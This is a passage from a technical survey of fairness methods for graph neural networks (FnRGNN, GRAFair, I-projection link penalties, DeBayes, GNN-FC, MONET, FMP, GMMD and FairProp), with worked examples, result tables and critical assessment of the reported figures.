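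One ablation isolates the MMD penalty by removing it and keeping the rest. Error is mean squared error, and distance is the reported Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions:

| Graph | Error, plain model | Error, without MMD | Error, full | Distance, plain model | Distance, without MMD | Distance, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.468 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.0206 | 0.0112 | 0.0055 |
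| Pokec-n | 0.484 | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.0181 | 0.0036 | 0.0018 |
| NBA | 5.305 | 0.170 | 0.150 | 1.0585 | 0.0561 | 0.0070 |
| German | 1.486 | 0.807 | 0.699 | 0.0372 | 0.0524 | 0.0217 |

Adding MMD at least halved the distance on every graph and lowered the error by 12–35%. However, the reported distances cannot match the paper's definition. A Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means, but for the full model on Pokec-z, Park and Lim report a distance of 0.0055 and a difference in means of 0.0171. The results for NBA and German have the same inconsistency. The distances may come from a different sample or scale, so they are at best a relative measure.

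FnRGNN also weights each link during message passing by the similarity of the two nodes' features, and reduces the weight further if the nodes belong to different groups. This should work against the penalties, because averaging mostly over a node's own group tends to make the groups easier to tell apart. Removing this weighting left the reported distance almost unchanged on Pokec-z and raised it on the other graphs. The ablation also removed the feature similarity weights, so it does not isolate the effect of reducing the weight of cross-group links.

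A further ablation matches only the means and was meant to show the value of matching full distributions. Its figures are the same as those of a separate baseline, a GCN with mean matching, except for one error value on NBA that differs by a factor of ten. That baseline also lacks the MMD penalty and the link weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Sinkhorn term. It does show on real data, as the groups {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} did in a small example, that matching means can leave variances different. On Pokec-z, mean matching reduced the difference in means to 0.0084, half that of FnRGNN, but left a difference in variance of 0.1074, about 23 times as large as FnRGNN's.

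## Penalties on information and on predicted links

Shrinking the embeddings can lower a distance penalty without removing any information about the sensitive attribute s. Mutual information avoids this problem because rescaling the embeddings doesn't change it. An adversary estimates mutual information by training a discriminator, while GRAFair (2024) uses bounds that don't need one. A 2021 penalty, also based on information theory, applies to predicted links and measures how far a link model is from the nearest fair one.

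### GRAFair's objective

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, took GRAFair's objective, the conditional fairness bottleneck, from Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, who had developed it for data without links. With G as the graph data, h as the embedding, y as the label and I as mutual information, training should minimise

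I(s; h) + I(G; h | s, y) − α · I(y; h | s)

The first term is the information the embedding carries about s, the second is detail about the graph that concerns neither s nor the label, and the third is information about the label that s does not supply. The weight α sets how much the third term counts.

The encoder computes h from G alone, so everything h reveals about s or y comes from G. The total information therefore splits into three parts:

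I(G; h) = I(s; h) + I(y; h | s) + I(G; h | s, y)

Substituting this into the objective leaves only two terms, with β = α + 1:

I(G; h) − β · I(y; h | s)

The sensitive attribute now appears only as a condition in the second term, so the decoder, which predicts the label, receives s along with the embedding during training. A copy of s inside the embedding would raise I(G; h) by up to 0.693 nats without improving the predictions, so training discourages the encoder from including it.

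That reason no longer applies when a feature reveals s but also helps to predict the label. In the earlier example, a feature always equals the label and is 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Passing it on raises the penalized term, I(G; h), by 0.693 nats and the rewarded term, I(y; h | s), by 0.500 nats. It therefore scores better than a constant embedding when β exceeds 0.693/0.500 = 1.39, and a probe can then guess the group correctly 80% of the time.

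Zhang and colleagues chose β from 100, 500 and 1,000. At β = 1,000, removing all of the embedding's information about a binary s would offset a loss of at most 0.0007 nats of label information. At these settings, GRAFair can therefore be expected to remove only information that the task hardly needs. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used β values from 1 to 50 on census data. At β = 1.96, a logistic regression on their embeddings had a ΔDP of 0 points, compared with 2 points for the adversarial method CFAIR. Both accuracy and ΔDP rose with β.

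### Which way the bounds err

Neither mutual information term is practical to compute exactly. GRAFair's encoder is a variational graph autoencoder, which gives each node a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a fixed vector. The embedding is a random draw, h = μ + σ · ε, where ε is standard normal noise. Writing the draw this way lets gradients reach μ and σ. The training loss, averaged over nodes, is

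L = KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) − β · log p(y | h, s)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and p(y | h, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label. Each term replaces one of the mutual informations:

- The KL term is at least as large as I(G; h). The excess is the divergence between the overall distribution of embeddings and the standard normal.
- The average of log p(y | h, s), plus a constant that depends only on the data, is at most I(y; h | s). The shortfall is the decoder's own error.

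The loss subtracts the second term, so both errors increase the loss, and L is an upper bound on the objective up to a constant. A weak discriminator has the opposite effect because it leads to an underestimate of the information about s.

The KL term also penalizes the encoder for shrinking the embeddings, because the standard normal has a fixed width. In one dimension, with μ = 1 and σ = 1, the term equals 0.5 nats. Multiplying both μ and σ by 0.01 raises it to 4.1 nats.

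An upper bound on the whole objective still does not usefully limit leakage. The KL term is an upper bound on I(s; h), but a binary s carries at most 0.693 nats, so the bound is informative only when the KL term is below that value. With β in the hundreds, the loss does little to make the KL term that small. Unlike the original, the graph version also assumes that each node depends only on nodes within a few steps of it, so that the loss can treat nodes separately.

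### GRAFair against adversarial methods

Zhang and colleagues compared GRAFair with FairGNN and FairVGNN over five runs. These are the results with a GCN encoder, in percentages or points, with standard deviations for ΔDP:

| Graph | Model | F1 | ΔDP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | GCN | 77.5 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Bail | FairGNN | 78.1 | 6.5 ± 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Bail | FairVGNN | 80.1 | 6.2 ± 0.5 | 4.4 |
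| Bail | GRAFair | 92.1 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Credit | GCN | 80.1 | 7.5 ± 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Credit | FairGNN | 76.7 | 13.5 ± 5.0 | 12.9 |
| Credit | FairVGNN | 87.6 | 2.3 ± 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Credit | GRAFair | 87.8 | 1.2 ± 0.8 | 0.4 |
| German | GCN | 79.0 | 43.2 ± 4.4 | 32.8 |
| German | FairGNN | 81.8 | 38.3 ± 5.0 | 27.6 |
| German | FairVGNN | 82.5 | 1.4 ± 2.6 | 0.9 |
| German | GRAFair | 81.0 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.8 |

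GRAFair has the lowest ΔDP on all three graphs, but its results on German and Credit look like those of a model that approves nearly everyone. On German, its F1 was 80.95 with a standard deviation of 0.00, which is exactly the score from approving every client in a test set with 68% good risks. On Credit, predicting that nobody defaults gives an F1 of 87.6, 0.2 points below GRAFair's. When the encoder was GraphSAGE, another common GNN, adding noise to the features changed no predictions on Credit. Near-constant predictions would also explain much of the stability on these two graphs.

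On Bail, the remaining dataset, GRAFair's advantage is large. Its F1 is 14.6 points above the GCN's, but most of that increase must come from the architecture, since a version trained without the KL term already reached an F1 of 90.4. The ablation does support giving s to the decoder. When the decoder didn't receive s, F1 was almost the same at 92.0, but ΔDP was 13.1 points instead of 1.2. Removing the KL term raised ΔDP to 5.3.

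Another comparison on Bail casts some doubt on these figures. A classifier with an F1 near 100 reproduces the labels almost exactly, so its ΔDP must be close to the difference between the groups' true rates. GRAFair with GraphSAGE had an F1 of 99.3 and a ΔDP of 1.5, while FairGT, a graph transformer in the same experiments, had 98.0 and 5.3. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two models were evaluated on different test sets.

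It is also unclear how well the embeddings would work without s. Zhang and colleagues write that the trained encoder's output can be used alone, but their pseudocode computes the predictions from h and s together. A new classifier trained only on the embeddings might have different gaps. They report no probe for s, so their experiments do not show how much information about s remains in the embeddings.

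GRAFair was usually faster than the adversarial methods. With a GCN on Bail, it took 0.021 seconds per epoch, compared with 0.035 for FairGNN and 0.53 for FairVGNN.

### The nearest fair link model

The other penalty leaves the embeddings alone and constrains the predicted links. Buyl and De Bie (2021), in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, start from a model that gives each pair of nodes a link probability f(u,v). They look for the fair model g that is closest to f, and use the distance between the two as the penalty:

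L = L_task + λ · min over fair g of KL( g ‖ f )

The closest fair model is called the I-projection of f. The divergence for a single pair is g · log(g/f) + (1 − g) · log((1 − g)/(1 − f)), and the penalty is the sum of this divergence over all pairs.

The user chooses what counts as fair. Under demographic parity, the average of g has to equal the same number d for every combination of groups:

Σ g(u,v) = d · N_ab, summed over the N_ab pairs with one node in group a and one in group b

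Equal opportunity has the same form but sums only over pairs that are truly linked. Buyl and De Bie set d to the model's average. The parity condition is stricter than requiring a dyadic parity gap of zero, because it treats links between two men and links between two women as separate categories. The penalty would therefore be positive for the unfair model in the first section's example, which has a dyadic gap of zero.

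Each condition is linear in g, and the divergence is convex in g, so there is only one closest fair model. It also has a simple form. The log-odds of every pair in the same combination of groups shift by the same amount c_ab:

log( g/(1 − g) ) = log( f/(1 − f) ) + c_ab

The shifts maximise

Σ d · N_ab · c_ab − Σ log( 1 − f(u,v) + f(u,v) · exp(c_ab) )

where the first sum runs over combinations of groups and the second over pairs of nodes. The maximum equals the penalty.

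Training is therefore still a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, as in adversarial debiasing, but the inner problem is much easier. The function is concave, so any local maximum is also the global one, and two groups need only three shifts, compared with the thousands of weights in a typical discriminator. The inner problem can be solved almost exactly after every update of the link model, starting from the previous solution, so the solution stays current as the link model changes. Stopping early would understate the unfairness, as a weak discriminator does, but here the error is easy to detect because every group average of g equals d at the solution.

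Suppose a model predicts links with probability 0.3 within groups and 0.1 across groups, and there are equally many pairs of each kind. The average is 0.2, so the nearest fair model has 0.2 everywhere:

| | Same-group pairs | Cross-group pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability f | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Fair probability g | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shift in log-odds | −0.54 | +0.81 |
| Divergence per pair (nats) | 0.026 | 0.044 |

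The penalty averages 0.035 nats per pair. If probabilities varied within each kind of pair, the common shift would keep their order.

With g held fixed, the slope of the penalty with respect to a pair's log-odds is f − g, which is 0.1 for same-group pairs and −0.1 for cross-group pairs here. The fair model therefore acts as a second set of labels. Like the adversarial score, the penalty flattens near the solution. If the probabilities were 0.21 and 0.19, the gap would be a tenth as large, but the penalty would be about a hundredth as large, at 0.0003 nats. A model that gives every pair the same probability also has a penalty of zero, so the task loss is still needed to prevent this collapse.

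### DeBayes and the adversarial filters

Buyl and De Bie compared the penalty with Bose and Hamilton's adversarial filters (Compositional Fairness Constraints, or CFC) and with their own earlier method, *DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020), which uses neither an adversary nor a penalty. DeBayes modifies Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), which predicts links from a prior probability and the distance between two embeddings. The ordinary prior reflects how many links each node has. DeBayes trains with a prior that also includes how many links each node has to each group, so the embeddings don't have to represent this pattern. It switches back to the ordinary prior for predictions.

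The 2021 experiments used three networks:

- Polblogs has 1,222 political blogs and 16,714 hyperlinks, with party as the sensitive attribute.
- MovieLens-100K links users to the films they rated, with age in seven brackets as the sensitive attribute.
- Facebook has 3,955 users and 85,482 friendships, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

Buyl and De Bie report averages over ten runs, with λ = 100 for the penalty. Polblogs is the hardest test because party strongly predicts links there. In the table, the parity gap is the largest difference in average predicted link probability between any two combinations of groups, measured over all pairs. The opportunity gap is the same measure computed only over true links. Leakage is the AUC of a logistic regression probe that predicts party. "Dot product" is a simple model that scores a link by the inner product of two embeddings, as CFC does. All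 figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model on Polblogs | AUC | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC, no adversary | 93.8 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 97.7 |
| CFC, λ = 100 | 78.9 | 5.8 | 9.6 | 85.9 |
| CFC, λ = 1,000 | 54.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 59.5 |
| Dot product | 89.5 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 97.5 |
| Dot product, parity penalty | 74.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 50.0 |
| Dot product, opportunity penalty | 89.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 94.6 |
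| CNE | 96.2 | 7.7 | 22.6 | 97.9 |
| CNE, parity penalty | 88.2 | 1.0 | 15.1 | 76.5 |
| CNE, opportunity penalty | 95.9 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 97.1 |
| DeBayes | 93.7 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 69.9 |

The penalty narrowed fairness gaps more than the adversary did for each point of AUC lost. CFC with λ = 100 and the dot product with the parity penalty both lost about 15 points of AUC relative to their own starting models, but the parity gap fell by 60% for CFC and by 96% for the penalty. The opportunity penalty reduced its target gap by 71% and lowered AUC by only 0.3 points. The two starting models differ because Buyl and De Bie's dot product implementation is not the one in CFC.

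DeBayes did better than the parity penalty on Polblogs. It had about the same parity gap as CNE with the penalty, but its AUC was 5.5 points higher and its opportunity gap was less than half as large. Buyl and De Bie write that DeBayes did not improve fairness over CNE, but that is true only of the other two graphs. On MovieLens, DeBayes had a parity gap of 6.2 points, compared with 4.6 for CNE and 1.3 for CNE with the parity penalty, and all three had an AUC between 90 and 92.

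The penalty did not always work. On MovieLens, it raised the parity gap from 2.4 to 3.4 points for the dot product model and from 2.9 to 4.1 points for a GCN-based autoencoder. Buyl and De Bie also report results for only one value of λ for the penalty, so each model has a single point rather than a full trade-off curve.

A model can lower the parity gap in probabilities by moving all scores closer together without changing their ranking. Buyl and De Bie therefore also measured how well a pair's score predicts which groups its nodes belong to, where an AUC of 50 is no better than chance. On Polblogs, the parity penalty lowered this AUC from 73.8 to 57.0 for the dot product, so the ranking became fairer too.

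The penalty slows training. The dot product model took 200 seconds to train on Facebook without it and 1,169 with the parity version, though CFC took 3,494. The shifts depend on all 7.8 million pairs of users in the Facebook graph, but a fairly small sample of pairs gave a good estimate of the penalty, so sampling would make larger graphs feasible.

*fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) later extended the projection penalty to ordinary classifiers. On four tabular datasets, it had a higher AUC than an adversarial loss at the same level of demographic parity or equal opportunity. It also beat a simpler penalty on the difference between group averages, which pushes all scores in a group in the same direction by similar amounts, while the projection adjusts each score differently. But the projection usually made both fairness and AUC worse when the goal was predictive parity, meaning that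 positive predictions are right equally often in each group. That criterion divides by the number of positive predictions, so it becomes linear only if the program fixes its value in advance.

### Fair predictions from revealing embeddings

GRAFair limits what the embeddings contain, so that later classifiers have less information about s to use. The projection penalty requires only that the current link predictions meet a chosen criterion, so the embeddings may still reveal s.

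On Polblogs, a probe could still identify a blog's party from embeddings trained with the opportunity penalty, with an AUC of 94.6 for the dot product and 97.1 for CNE. On Facebook, the same penalty raised leakage of gender from 63.0 to 76.9 for the dot product while reducing the opportunity gap from 1.5 to 0.5 points. The parity penalty hid party better, but the leakage of exactly 50.0 in the table may overstate how well. Buyl and De Bie explain that the best setting for the probe was regularisation so strong that it learned nothing. A nonlinear probe might have found more information about party.

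Buyl and De Bie had already found that measured leakage depends on the type of probe. On a co-author network, DeBayes made an author's continent harder for a logistic regression to predict, but a nonlinear classifier could still separate the continents well. CFC made the continent hard to predict for both classifiers, but it reduced AUC much more than DeBayes did. On MovieLens, both methods reduced leakage of gender to about chance, yet neither made the predicted links nearly as fair as random predictions.

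### Parity penalties on node labels

The simplest output penalties skip the projection and put the fairness metrics directly into the loss. *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information* (Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes, 2025) does this for node classification in a library called GNN-FC. The library computes ΔDP and ΔEO from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, and adds them to the loss of any GNN with a separate weight for each.

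The ΔDP term is FairGNN's covariance penalty divided by p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the nodes. GNN-FC therefore resembles FairGNN without the adversary and the estimator, and it uses s only for the labelled nodes.

Both gaps can be zero at once even if the groups' true rates differ, but the model must then make errors. If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 are creditworthy, a model that approves 60% of each group, including every creditworthy applicant, must approve a third of the uncreditworthy applicants in group 1.

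Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative nodes. Constant predictions score only 50% on it, so it exposes the collapse that F1 can hide on German and Credit. The table gives means over five runs, in percentages or points:

| Graph | Labelled nodes | Balanced accuracy: GCN / GCN with penalty / FairGNN | ΔDP: GCN / GCN with penalty / FairGNN |
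|---|---|---|---|
| German | 100 | 59.7 / 60.0 / 61.0 | 5.6 / 2.0 / 10.0 |
| Bail | 100 | 91.1 / 91.9 / 90.4 | 7.2 / 6.9 / 6.9 |
| Credit | 6,000 | 64.2 / 64.3 / 63.7 | 9.6 / 1.5 / 11.1 |
| NBA | 100 | 65.5 / 67.9 / 68.3 | 7.2 / 8.5 / 7.7 |
| Pokec-n | 500 | 64.7 / 66.3 / 68.3 | 1.9 / 1.5 / 4.2 |

The only clear improvement over the plain GCN is on Credit, where ΔDP fell by 84% with no loss of balanced accuracy. Credit also has by far the most labelled nodes. With only 100 labelled nodes, each group's average comes from a few dozen people, and a model can equalise those averages without equalising the averages in the test set. On German, the standard deviation of the GCN's ΔDP was 7.6 points, larger than the improvement.

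The GCN with the penalty had a lower ΔDP than FairGNN on three graphs, but FairGNN had the higher balanced accuracy on two of them. The comparison favours the penalty because Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues tuned its two weights on a validation score that included both fairness gaps, but kept FairGNN's settings from the original publication.

Adding the same penalty to FairGNN lowered its ΔDP on all five graphs. ΔDP fell from 11.1 to 1.2 points on Credit, but by less than 0.1 points on Bail. Balanced accuracy did not fall on any graph. FairGNN already has a covariance penalty, so the gain on Credit may come mostly from better-tuned weights.

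The method failed with GraphSAGE on German, where ΔDP rose from 7.0 to 11.6 points. A longer search for the weights reduced it to 8.4, still above the 7.0 without the penalty. The penalty adds little computation. On German, it increased a GCN's training time from 1.9 to 2.5 seconds, while FairVGNN took 47 seconds.

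## Fairness constraints built into the encoder

A fairness penalty in the loss encourages equal treatment of the training nodes but does not ensure it for other nodes. Other methods build a constraint into the calculation of the embeddings, so it applies to every node, labelled or not, whose sensitive attribute s the developer knows. Training can then use an ordinary task loss.

### MONET: embeddings orthogonal to the attribute

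*MONET* (Palowitch and Perozzi, 2019) starts from GloVe, a model that learns embeddings from random walks along the links. Two nodes that often occur close together on these walks get embeddings with a large inner product. MONET gives every node a second vector, computed from its sensitive attributes by a layer of trainable weights, and adds the inner products of these vectors to the model. The second set can then explain the links that depend on the sensitive attributes, so training puts less pressure on the main embeddings to explain them.

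This separation is not enough. Palowitch and Perozzi prove, for a simplified version of the model, that the expected association between the two sets grows at least in proportion to the number of nodes. MONET therefore also applies a projection. Let W be the matrix of main embeddings, Z the matrix of attribute vectors, and Q a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Z. At every training step, MONET replaces W with

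W⊥ = W − Q(QᵀW)

and applies the same operation to the gradient update. Afterwards ZᵀW⊥ is exactly zero, so no column of the embeddings has any linear association with any column of Z.

When there are two groups and their attribute vectors are linearly independent, MONET's projection subtracts each group's mean from its embeddings. This guarantees only that both groups have a mean of zero. For example, groups with embeddings {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} already have zero means, so MONET would leave them unchanged, even though a nonlinear probe can identify every node's group.

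### MONET against an adversary

In 2020, Palowitch and Perozzi, in *Debiasing Graph Representations via Metadata-Orthogonal Training*, compared the method with an adversary on a network of 1,107 political blogs, half liberal and half conservative. They adapted Bose and Hamilton's approach to GloVe, using a discriminator with two layers. The table shows the squared size of ZᵀW, averaged over ten runs:

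| Embeddings | Association with party |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 6,559 |
| GloVe with an adversary | 4,355 |
| GloVe with separate attribute vectors, no projection | 2,065 |
| Random vectors | 283 |
| MONET | 0.013 |

These figures necessarily favour MONET, because its projection sets the measured quantity to zero. The measure also depends on the scale of the embeddings, and it uses the raw party labels in place of Z for methods without attribute vectors. Even random vectors, which contain no information about party, score 283.

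Probes are better evidence. A linear classifier predicted party from MONET's embeddings no better than from random vectors, but it was more accurate on the adversarially trained embeddings. A nonlinear classifier could predict party from all the trained embeddings, but it was least accurate on MONET's, even though MONET's method is linear.

The test did not measure utility, so it does not show how much either method reduced it. The adversary's result also depends on its fairness weight, as in Buyl and De Bie's tests on a similar blog network.

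Palowitch and Perozzi did measure utility in a second experiment, which left out the adversary because the attribute was a number, not a category. They added fake ratings to MovieLens-100K so that a recommender would associate a target film with ten others. They gave MONET the number of known attackers for each film, but only half the attackers were known. MONET let at most one of the ten films into the target's 20 nearest neighbours, while every other method let in at least five. MONET's score for retrieving related films was about 8.5 times that of random vectors. A simpler correction, which subtracts one "attack direction" from finished embeddings, retrieved films more accurately but let in about 7.5 of the ten. MONET took 442 seconds to train, compared with 357 for GloVe.

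### Message passing as gradient descent

MONET's tests used a table of trainable vectors, without message passing. In a GNN, another round of averaging can separate group means that a projection has just made equal. The later methods therefore change message passing itself, treating it as the solution of an optimisation problem.

Let X hold the nodes' vectors before propagation and F the vectors after it. Consider the objective

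½ ‖F − X‖² + (λₛ/2) · Σ ‖ Fᵢ/√(dᵢ+1) − Fⱼ/√(dⱼ+1) ‖²

where the sum runs over linked pairs and dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i. The first term keeps each vector close to its starting value, and the second makes linked nodes similar. The gradient is F − X + λₛ(F − ÃF), with Ã as the scaled adjacency matrix from the first section. One gradient step of size γ = 1/(1 + λₛ) gives

F ← γX + (1 − γ)ÃF

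This is the propagation rule of APPNP. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* sets out the same correspondence for other GNNs. A GCN layer, for example, takes one step on the second term alone, starting from X.

Suppose two linked nodes start at 0 and 1, with λₛ = 1 and therefore γ = 0.5. The step moves each node halfway to their average of 0.5, giving 0.25 and 0.75. The objective falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

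Nothing in this objective refers to s. Adding a fairness term to the objective changes the gradient, and so produces a different message-passing rule.

### FMP and GMMD

FMP, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in February 2022, was the earlier of two such methods. It adds the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities, summed over classes and multiplied by a weight λ_f. The absolute value in this term has no gradient at zero, so FMP rewrites it as a maximum:

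λ_f · |p| = max over u between −λ_f and λ_f of u · p

Here p is the gap for one class. Each layer propagates the vectors, moves u in the direction of the current gap, clips u to ±λ_f, and adjusts the vectors to reduce u · p. In FMP, u therefore acts as a small adversary with only one number per class. But the predicted probabilities make the problem non-convex, and Kariotakis and Konar point out that the layers may not reach its optimum.

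GMMD, the 2023 method of Zhu and colleagues, adds maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the objective instead. Let kᵢⱼ = exp(−α‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖²) be the kernel similarity of two nodes, and N₀ and N₁ the group sizes. For a node i in group 0, the negative gradient of MMD² is

4α · [ (1/(N₀N₁)) Σ kᵢⱼ (Fⱼ − Fᵢ), over group 1 − (1/N₀²) Σ kᵢⱼ (Fⱼ − Fᵢ), over group 0 ]

The first sum pulls the node towards members of the other group, and the second pushes it away from members of its own. Both sums give the largest weights to similar nodes. GMMD multiplies this expression by γλ_f and adds it to the propagation rule, so each layer reduces both unsmoothness and MMD.

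In an example with α = ½, group 0 has nodes at 0 and 1, and group 1 has nodes at 1 and 2. For the node at 0, the push from its own group's node at 1 cancels the pull from the other group's node at 1. Only the pull from the node at 2 remains, and the expression equals 0.14. For group 0's node at 1, the push from the node at 0 and the pull from the node at 2 act in the same direction and add up to 0.61. With γλ_f = 0.1 and no smoothing, group 0 moves to {0.01, 1.06} and group 1 to {0.94, 1.99}, which reduces the distance between their means from 1 to 0.93.

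To save time, GMMD samples the same number of nodes from each group in every training round. A faster variant, GMMD-S, keeps only the pull between groups. This pull has a minus sign in the paper's description but a plus sign in its derivation. Without the push, giving every node the same embedding would minimise the fairness term, so GMMD-S relies on the rest of the objective and the task loss to prevent this collapse.

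Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the groups' mean embeddings and argue that GMMD lowers it. The bound contains the factor

3 − (1/N₀ + 1/N₁) · κ

where κ is the average similarity between the groups, a number from 0 to 1. With 500 nodes per group, raising κ from 0 to 1 lowers this factor only from 3 to 2.996. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect fairness, and the case for GMMD rests on experiments. During training, ΔDP did fall as the similarity between groups rose. GMMD also had a lower average ΔDP on German, Credit and Bail than a GCN with an MMD penalty in its loss.

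In the experiments, raising λₛ, which controls the smoothing term, lowered the demographic parity gap (ΔDP) on Bail but increased it on German, where more of the links join members of the same group. Adding layers steadily lowered ΔDP, while utility rose at first and then fell as the embeddings became too uniform.

### FairProp and the two sources of a parity gap

FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar presented in October 2026, replaces the fairness term with a constraint that the groups' mean embeddings be equal. The choice of constraint follows from a bound on the parity gap. For two classes, let p̄₀ and p̄₁ be the groups' average predicted probabilities of the positive class. Then

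| p̄₀ − p̄₁ | ≤ (L/√2) · ( ‖W‖ · δ + 2 · max √tr(W C Wᵀ) )

W is the weight matrix of the output layer, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. δ is the distance between the groups' mean embeddings. C is the covariance of the embeddings within a group, so the square root measures how widely that group's scores spread around their mean. The maximum is the value for the group with the wider spread. L is ½ for the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities.

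The proof compares each group's average prediction with the prediction for its average embedding. These two differ only because softmax is nonlinear, and the difference is at most L times the spread. The predictions for the two groups' average embeddings differ by at most L · ‖W‖ · δ. Adding this difference to the first difference for each group gives the bound.

Link prediction has a similar bound with both terms. When the model predicts a number with a linear output layer, the spread term disappears, and equal means guarantee equal average predictions.

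For classification, the bound is more useful for identifying the causes of a gap than for limiting its size. If each of the two class scores has a standard deviation of 1 within the groups, the spread term alone equals 1, the largest possible gap. The bound also applies to average probabilities, while the reported ΔDP is calculated from yes-or-no decisions. The bound is still much tighter than an earlier one for FairGAT, a GNN that changes link weights to reduce disparity, because the earlier bound's spread term grows with the square root of the number of nodes.

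### The projection on four nodes

FairProp first applies an ordinary network to each node's features, as APPNP does. It then repeats two operations, ten times in the experiments: one round of APPNP propagation, and a projection that replaces each embedding h with

h + (mean of all nodes) − (mean of the node's group)

This is the smallest total change, in squared distance, that makes the group means equal. For two groups, it differs from MONET's projection only in adding back the overall mean. It has no trainable parameters and requires less computation than the propagation.

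Take four nodes with one-dimensional embeddings. The group means are 1 and 5, and the overall mean is 3:

| Node | Group | Embedding | Shift | New embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 5 |

Both groups now average 3, so a linear model that predicts a number will have the same average prediction for both. The distances within each group are unchanged, and group 1 is still twice as spread out as group 0. A classifier that approves everyone above 1.5 would approve both members of group 0 and one of the two in group 1, a ΔDP of 50 percentage points. These are the earlier groups {−1, 1} and {−2, 2} shifted up by 3, so a nonlinear probe would still identify every node's group.

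FairProp can also penalise the spread within groups, but this did not help much. When Kariotakis and Konar tested the penalty on link prediction, the gap reached zero only at weights so high that AUC had collapsed. Their main results use the projection alone.

### Why FairProp projects at every step

A single projection after ordinary propagation would also make the group means equal, but it would move all members of a group by the same amount, regardless of their links. Projecting at every step approaches the solution of the smoothness problem under the constraint of equal group means, so the correction spreads along the links.

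Suppose the four nodes form a chain, A–B–C–D, and the embeddings 0, 2, 3 and 7 are the final result of ordinary propagation with γ = 0.1. The formula that Kariotakis and Konar derive for the constrained solution gives:

| Node | Ordinary propagation | Projected once | Projected at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2.39 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3.61 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1.39 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 4.61 |

Nodes B and C, which have a link to the other group, move less than A and D, which have none. The group means are equal either way, but here projecting at every step also reduces the spread within each group. The paper's simulated graph, with 40 nodes in one group and 240 in the other, shows the same effect.

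Because this problem is convex, the embeddings approach a unique solution for any fixed network weights. With γ = 0.1, each step reduces the distance from the solution by at least 10%, so up to 35% of the initial distance may remain after ten steps. The group means are equal at every step, even before the embeddings converge.

Kariotakis and Konar also argue that a single projection is unfair to minorities. In the simulated graph, it moves each minority node six times as far as each majority node. However, projecting at every step does not generally remove this imbalance. In any graph where all nodes have the same number of neighbours, their formula gives each group the same average shift under both methods, and only the distribution of shifts within each group differs.

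### Results over 20 runs

In node classification, FairProp greatly reduced ΔDP and cost at most 0.4 points of accuracy compared with APPNP, which uses the same architecture without the projection. Each cell shows accuracy and ΔDP, in percent and percentage points, averaged over 20 runs:

| Model | Credit | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 80.9 / 3.5 | 67.1 / 18.4 | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.7 / 6.6 |
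| FairProp | 80.8 / 0.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | 67.2 / 0.7 | 67.3 / 0.2 |
| FMP | 81.2 / 3.5 | 69.8 / 19.1 | 65.8 / 3.9 | 65.3 / 1.7 |
| FairGNN | 79.9 / 2.9 | 54.0 / 10.8 | 53.9 / 5.0 | 52.8 / 4.4 |
| FairVGNN | 80.0 / 0.8 | 65.5 / 19.5 | – | – |

FairVGNN has no Pokec results because it ran out of memory or took too long. The sensitive attribute on the Pokec graphs is gender, so the gaps are not comparable with Dai and Wang's, which are based on region. The Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants and is different from the larger Bail graph in earlier sections.

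The comparison with APPNP is strong evidence that the projection works, since little else differs between the two models. On Recidivism, a gap of 3.5 points remained even though the mean embeddings were equal, which fits the bound's second term. On Credit, accuracy is a poor measure of how much useful information the model kept, because a constant prediction scores almost as well.

The comparison with adversarial methods is weaker evidence. FairGNN's accuracy was only a few points above 50% on three of the four graphs, although Dai and Wang had reported about 70% on both Pokec graphs. Its accuracy on Recidivism had a standard deviation of 10 points. Kariotakis and Konar used published code and settings where they could, and those settings may not suit these versions of the data. FairVGNN came close to FairProp on Credit but did not reduce the gap on Recidivism. FairGAT, which has no adversary,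 was the strongest competing method on the Pokec graphs. It was 1.3 to 2.2 points more accurate than FairProp, with a ΔDP of 2.0 on Pokec-z and 2.3 on Pokec-n.

The link prediction tests used three networks of academic papers, joined by citations. The "sensitive attribute" was artificial: whether the number assigned to a paper's topic was odd or even. Each cell shows AUC, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the dyadic parity gap:

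| Model | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 0.908 / 0.031 | 0.885 / 0.014 | 0.957 / 0.081 |
| FairProp | 0.897 / 0.003 | 0.875 / 0.002 | 0.942 / 0.003 |
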